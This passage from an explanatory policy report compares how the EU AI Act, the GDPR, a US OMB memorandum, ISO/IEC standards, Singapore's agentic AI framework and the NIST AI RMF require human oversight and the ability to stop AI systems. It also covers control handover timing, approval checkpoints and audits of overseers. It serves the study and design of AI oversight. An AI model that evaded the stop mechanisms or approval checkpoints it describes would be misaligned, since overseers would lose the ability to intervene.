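A deployer also relies on information that its provider may not have. Punzi and colleagues worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions for developers of recruitment software. They chose the hard case of a company that builds its product on another firm's general-purpose model. The model reads CVs, scores applicants and helps draw up a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. The company that sells the finished system has to show that it complies, but the firm behind the model may keep the necessary technical details secret. The recruiter may then struggle to oversee scores that her supplier can't fully explain.

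The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues is meant to help providers collect evidence and reflect on their designs. The researchers leave empirical evaluation to future work, so it is not yet clear whether providers that answer the toolkit's questions build systems that people can control better.

### When the duties start

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The postponement covers the articles on records, information, oversight and deployers' duties.

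Older systems get more time, and some may never have to comply. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A benefits agency that installed a model in November 2027 could use it for almost three years without meeting Article 14. A private employer that bought hiring software in the same month might never have to meet Article 14 if the design stayed the same.

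The exemption also covers copies sold later. According to the amendment's recitals, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling others of the same type and model as long as the design is unchanged. This could give a provider a reason not to improve a poor override if the improvement would count as a significant change.

The amendment moved machinery out of the group to which Article 14 applies directly. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws already give equivalent protection, so that it can limit duties such as those in Article 14. Under the amendment, these limits may not lower the overall level of protection.

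### How would a provider show that oversight is effective?

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not define how to measure effectiveness. It sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch and no maximum time for stopping the system. The Act therefore leaves open the choice between checklists and experiments that Langer and colleagues describe.

European standards are supposed to fill in the details. If a company follows a harmonised standard, which is one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting standards for the Act, including one that covers logging, transparency and human oversight together. Buscemi and colleagues described the work as unfinished in December 2025, and in July 2026 the EU cited the delay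 as one reason for postponing the requirements. The amendment that postponed them also provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has produced a guideline on Article 14, but following national guidance does not create the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

Article 9 of the Act requires testing to ensure that a high-risk system complies with the requirements in the same part of the Act, including Article 14. The provider must test against metrics and thresholds that it has defined beforehand. Together, the two articles support an argument that a provider should test oversight with people and a working stop procedure. But the provider chooses the metrics, and for most uses in Annex III it also carries out the assessment without an outside body. A provider that measured only the model's accuracy,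 and confirmed on paper that a stop button existed, might never find out that operators can't use it in time.

The checklist by Buscemi and colleagues shows that interpretations of human oversight can extend well beyond the power to intervene. Of its seven checks under human agency and oversight, only manual override and supervisory control concern an operator's ability to take over or intervene. The others cover governance documents, informed consent, user preferences, opting in or out, and audit trails. Buscemi and colleagues also read Article 14 as requiring ultimate responsibility to remain with human operators. The article contains no such rule, and this reading could cause an operator to be held responsible for a system whose provider never gave her a working override.

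Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 requires a capability, but an authority can observe only procedure, such as whether the organisation appointed and trained an overseer. The capability also decays when a system works well, because the overseer gets so little practice. Bauer concludes that a provider can credibly certify effective oversight only by promising to pay if the work fails.

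For such a promise to compensate a client fully on average, it has to exceed the loss, because the client can't always prove that a failure occurred. If v is the loss, θ the probability of proving it and L the promised payment, then:

**L ≥ v / θ**

A client who stands to lose €100,000 and could prove the failure half the time would need a promised payment of at least €200,000. Courts may refuse to enforce that much. According to Bauer, American contract law limits such payments to compensation, but English courts can allow more since a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling if the clause protects a legitimate interest. He knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human oversight as a legitimate interest.

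Bauer runs a compliance firm, and his model uses calibrated rather than measured values. He is right that a training certificate is poor evidence of what an overseer can do. But authorities could look beyond procedure by ordering a timed stop drill or planting known errors in a review queue. A promise of payment is also a form of accountability. It would compensate the company that bought the system and might give the provider a reason to maintain oversight, but it would not by itself help the claimant whose payment stopped.

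Bauer also reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, but that EU member states must adopt a revised law on defective products by 9 December 2026. Under that law, a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This may make it easier to hold a provider responsible for harm, but it does not require anyone to be able to prevent that harm.

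### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies to many of these systems. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

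Baum and Laux note that many people read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, a role they call a gate. They regard oversight under Article 14 as a structurally different role, which they call a switch. If an official at the benefits office decides every case, the office's decisions may fall outside Article 22 even if nobody can switch off the model that advises her. If the office instead lets the model decide and gives an officer a reliable stop button, it may meet the part of Article 14 about stopping the system and still make decisions that Article 22 restricts.

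The same official could fill both roles, signing each decision and watching the system for faults, but Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem. An official who has approved 40 of the model's recommendations in a morning is badly placed to notice that the model has gone wrong, because she would also have to admit her own decisions were mistaken.

The word "solely" could make Article 22 easy to avoid. UWV's statement that no one had lost payments solely because of its algorithm is the kind of defence this wording encourages. European data protection authorities tried to prevent such avoidance in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under those guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

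In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that produced scores and left each loan decision to the bank. The court held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. An organisation therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by putting a person at the end of the process if the score has effectively settled the outcome before she sees it.

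The Commission took a similar approach in its 2026 draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to Bauer, adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category if that person can't actually overturn its output.

Article 22 is narrower than Article 14 in other respects. It covers decisions about individuals based on personal data, so it does not apply to an AI system that runs a water network. The person affected can use the right to contest her own case, but not to halt a model making the same mistake about thousands of other people.

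### High-impact AI in the US government

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued rules for US federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, which replaced one from the Biden administration. The memorandum applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It excludes national security systems.

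As issued, the memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices. They have to test a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, and train and assess the people who operate it. They must also provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use and, where appropriate, let people affected by a decision have a human review it and appeal.

When practicable, an agency must ensure that the system has a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. The fail-safe could be a person with a stop button, but it could also be software that shuts itself down. The practice puts oversight, intervention and accountability under one heading, so an agency could focus on naming a responsible official and pay less attention to whether that official can intervene.

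If a high-impact use of AI does not comply with the minimum practices, the memorandum requires the agency to safely stop using the AI until it does. In this respect the memorandum is stricter than a duty to install a stop button, and somebody in the agency must be able to withdraw the system and continue the service without it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for instance if following it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and the agency has to report the waiver to OMB.

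### A technical specification for controllability

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish voluntary standards. Their 2024 specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 is mainly about the controllability of automated AI systems. The two bodies define a system as controllable if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. The other agent may be a machine, so a system could meet this definition without being under human control.

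The specification covers a system's states, the transfer of control, uncertainty during a transfer, and ways to verify and validate controllability. An operator must first be able to observe the system's state, because she can't choose a sensible intervention if she can't tell whether a delivery robot is driving, waiting or stuck. The system must then be able to move from its current state to the one she wants, such as from driving to a safe stop.

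Transferring control between the system and its operator takes time and effort, which the specification treats as a cost. Suppose a self-driving truck is 20 seconds away from roadworks it can't handle when it alerts a remote operator. The alert takes one second, and she needs 12 seconds to understand the scene and three more to take over. She is in control after 16 seconds, four seconds before the truck reaches the roadworks. If she is busy with another truck for the first eight seconds, the transfer takes 24 seconds and the truck reaches the roadworks before she is ready.

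The designers have to decide what happens in that case. The truck might slow down as soon as it calls for help and pull over if nobody has accepted control after ten seconds. It also needs to show clearly who is in control, because it may have released the steering while the operator still thinks it is driving. The same problem arises when the operator hands control back.

Of the instruments compared here, TS 8200 most directly addresses how to take over a running system. But it is a framework for designers, and it is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. It also can't be used to determine whether a particular operator has enough time to take over, since that depends on her workload and how quickly the harm occurs.

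### A standard for management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, audits and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Buscemi and colleagues use its item on roles and responsibilities as a reference for checking that an organisation has defined and documented how it oversees AI. They note that the standard sets requirements for processes but does not specify how to verify compliance with the AI Act.

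The standard's guidance includes human reviewers with the authority to override a system's decisions. An organisation chooses among the standard's detailed controls according to its risks and must justify any it leaves out. It must be able to explain why it uses human review for one system and not for another, but it does not necessarily have to show that an override reaches the bank.

A certificate is therefore useful evidence that managers have assigned responsibilities and regularly review them, but it would be weak evidence that the duty officer could stop the benefits model tonight. An organisation could strengthen that evidence by including timed drills in its procedures, so that the auditor checks the results.

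### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The voluntary guidance recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly.

Human control appears in two of these areas. To limit risks, an organisation restricts the tools and data an agent can use and plans how to take a malfunctioning agent offline. For human accountability, it defines checkpoints where the agent needs a person's approval, for example before an irreversible action such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. The person must therefore be able to refuse an action before it takes effect, and someone must be able to shut the agent down.

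Because approval can become a formality, the framework also recommends training overseers to spot common failures and auditing whether their oversight works. This goes further than Article 14's requirement to enable people to stay aware of automation bias. To follow the advice, a company might plant a dangerous request among the ordinary ones, as Anthropic did with its testers, and change the checkpoints if most people approved it.

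A drawback of placing approval under accountability is that an organisation may treat the checkpoint mainly as a way to decide who answers for an action, and be satisfied once a named person has clicked "approve". The audit could reveal that this person approves everything, but the framework leaves each organisation to decide how to audit.

### The instruments compared

Article 14 is the only legally binding rule in the table that explicitly requires people to have a way to stop the system. It does not yet apply, and the Act leaves the provider to work out how to test whether people can use the stop. TS 8200 gives more detail on taking over a system but is voluntary. A benefits office could use both, with Article 14 as its list of necessary abilities and TS 8200 as a guide to planning the handover.

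| Instrument | Is control named separately? | Must a stop capability exist? | Must it be tested? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 14** | Yes, as human oversight | Yes, as appropriate and proportionate, with a halt in a safe state | Yes, through Article 9, but with no set measure for overseers | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028, with exemptions for older systems |
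| **GDPR, Article 22** | No, it restricts solely automated decisions | No, but some people can demand human intervention in their own case | No | Yes, already |
| **OMB memorandum M-25-21** | Partly, together with accountability | A fail-safe when practicable, and the agency must stop non-compliant uses | The system yes, the fail-safe not specifically | Yes, for US federal agencies' high-impact AI |
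| **ISO/IEC TS 8200** | Yes, as controllability | A means of intervention, by a human or another agent | It covers verification and validation | No |
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | No, human review is part of its guidance | No | No, auditors check the management system | No, unless a contract or law requires it |
| **Singapore's framework for AI agents** | Partly, under limits on risk and human accountability | Recommended, along with approval checkpoints | It recommends auditing human oversight | No |
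| **NIST AI RMF** | No, several subcategories cover parts of it | Yes, under MANAGE 2.4, if the organisation adopts it | The system's safety yes, the operator's ability to stop it not specifically | No |
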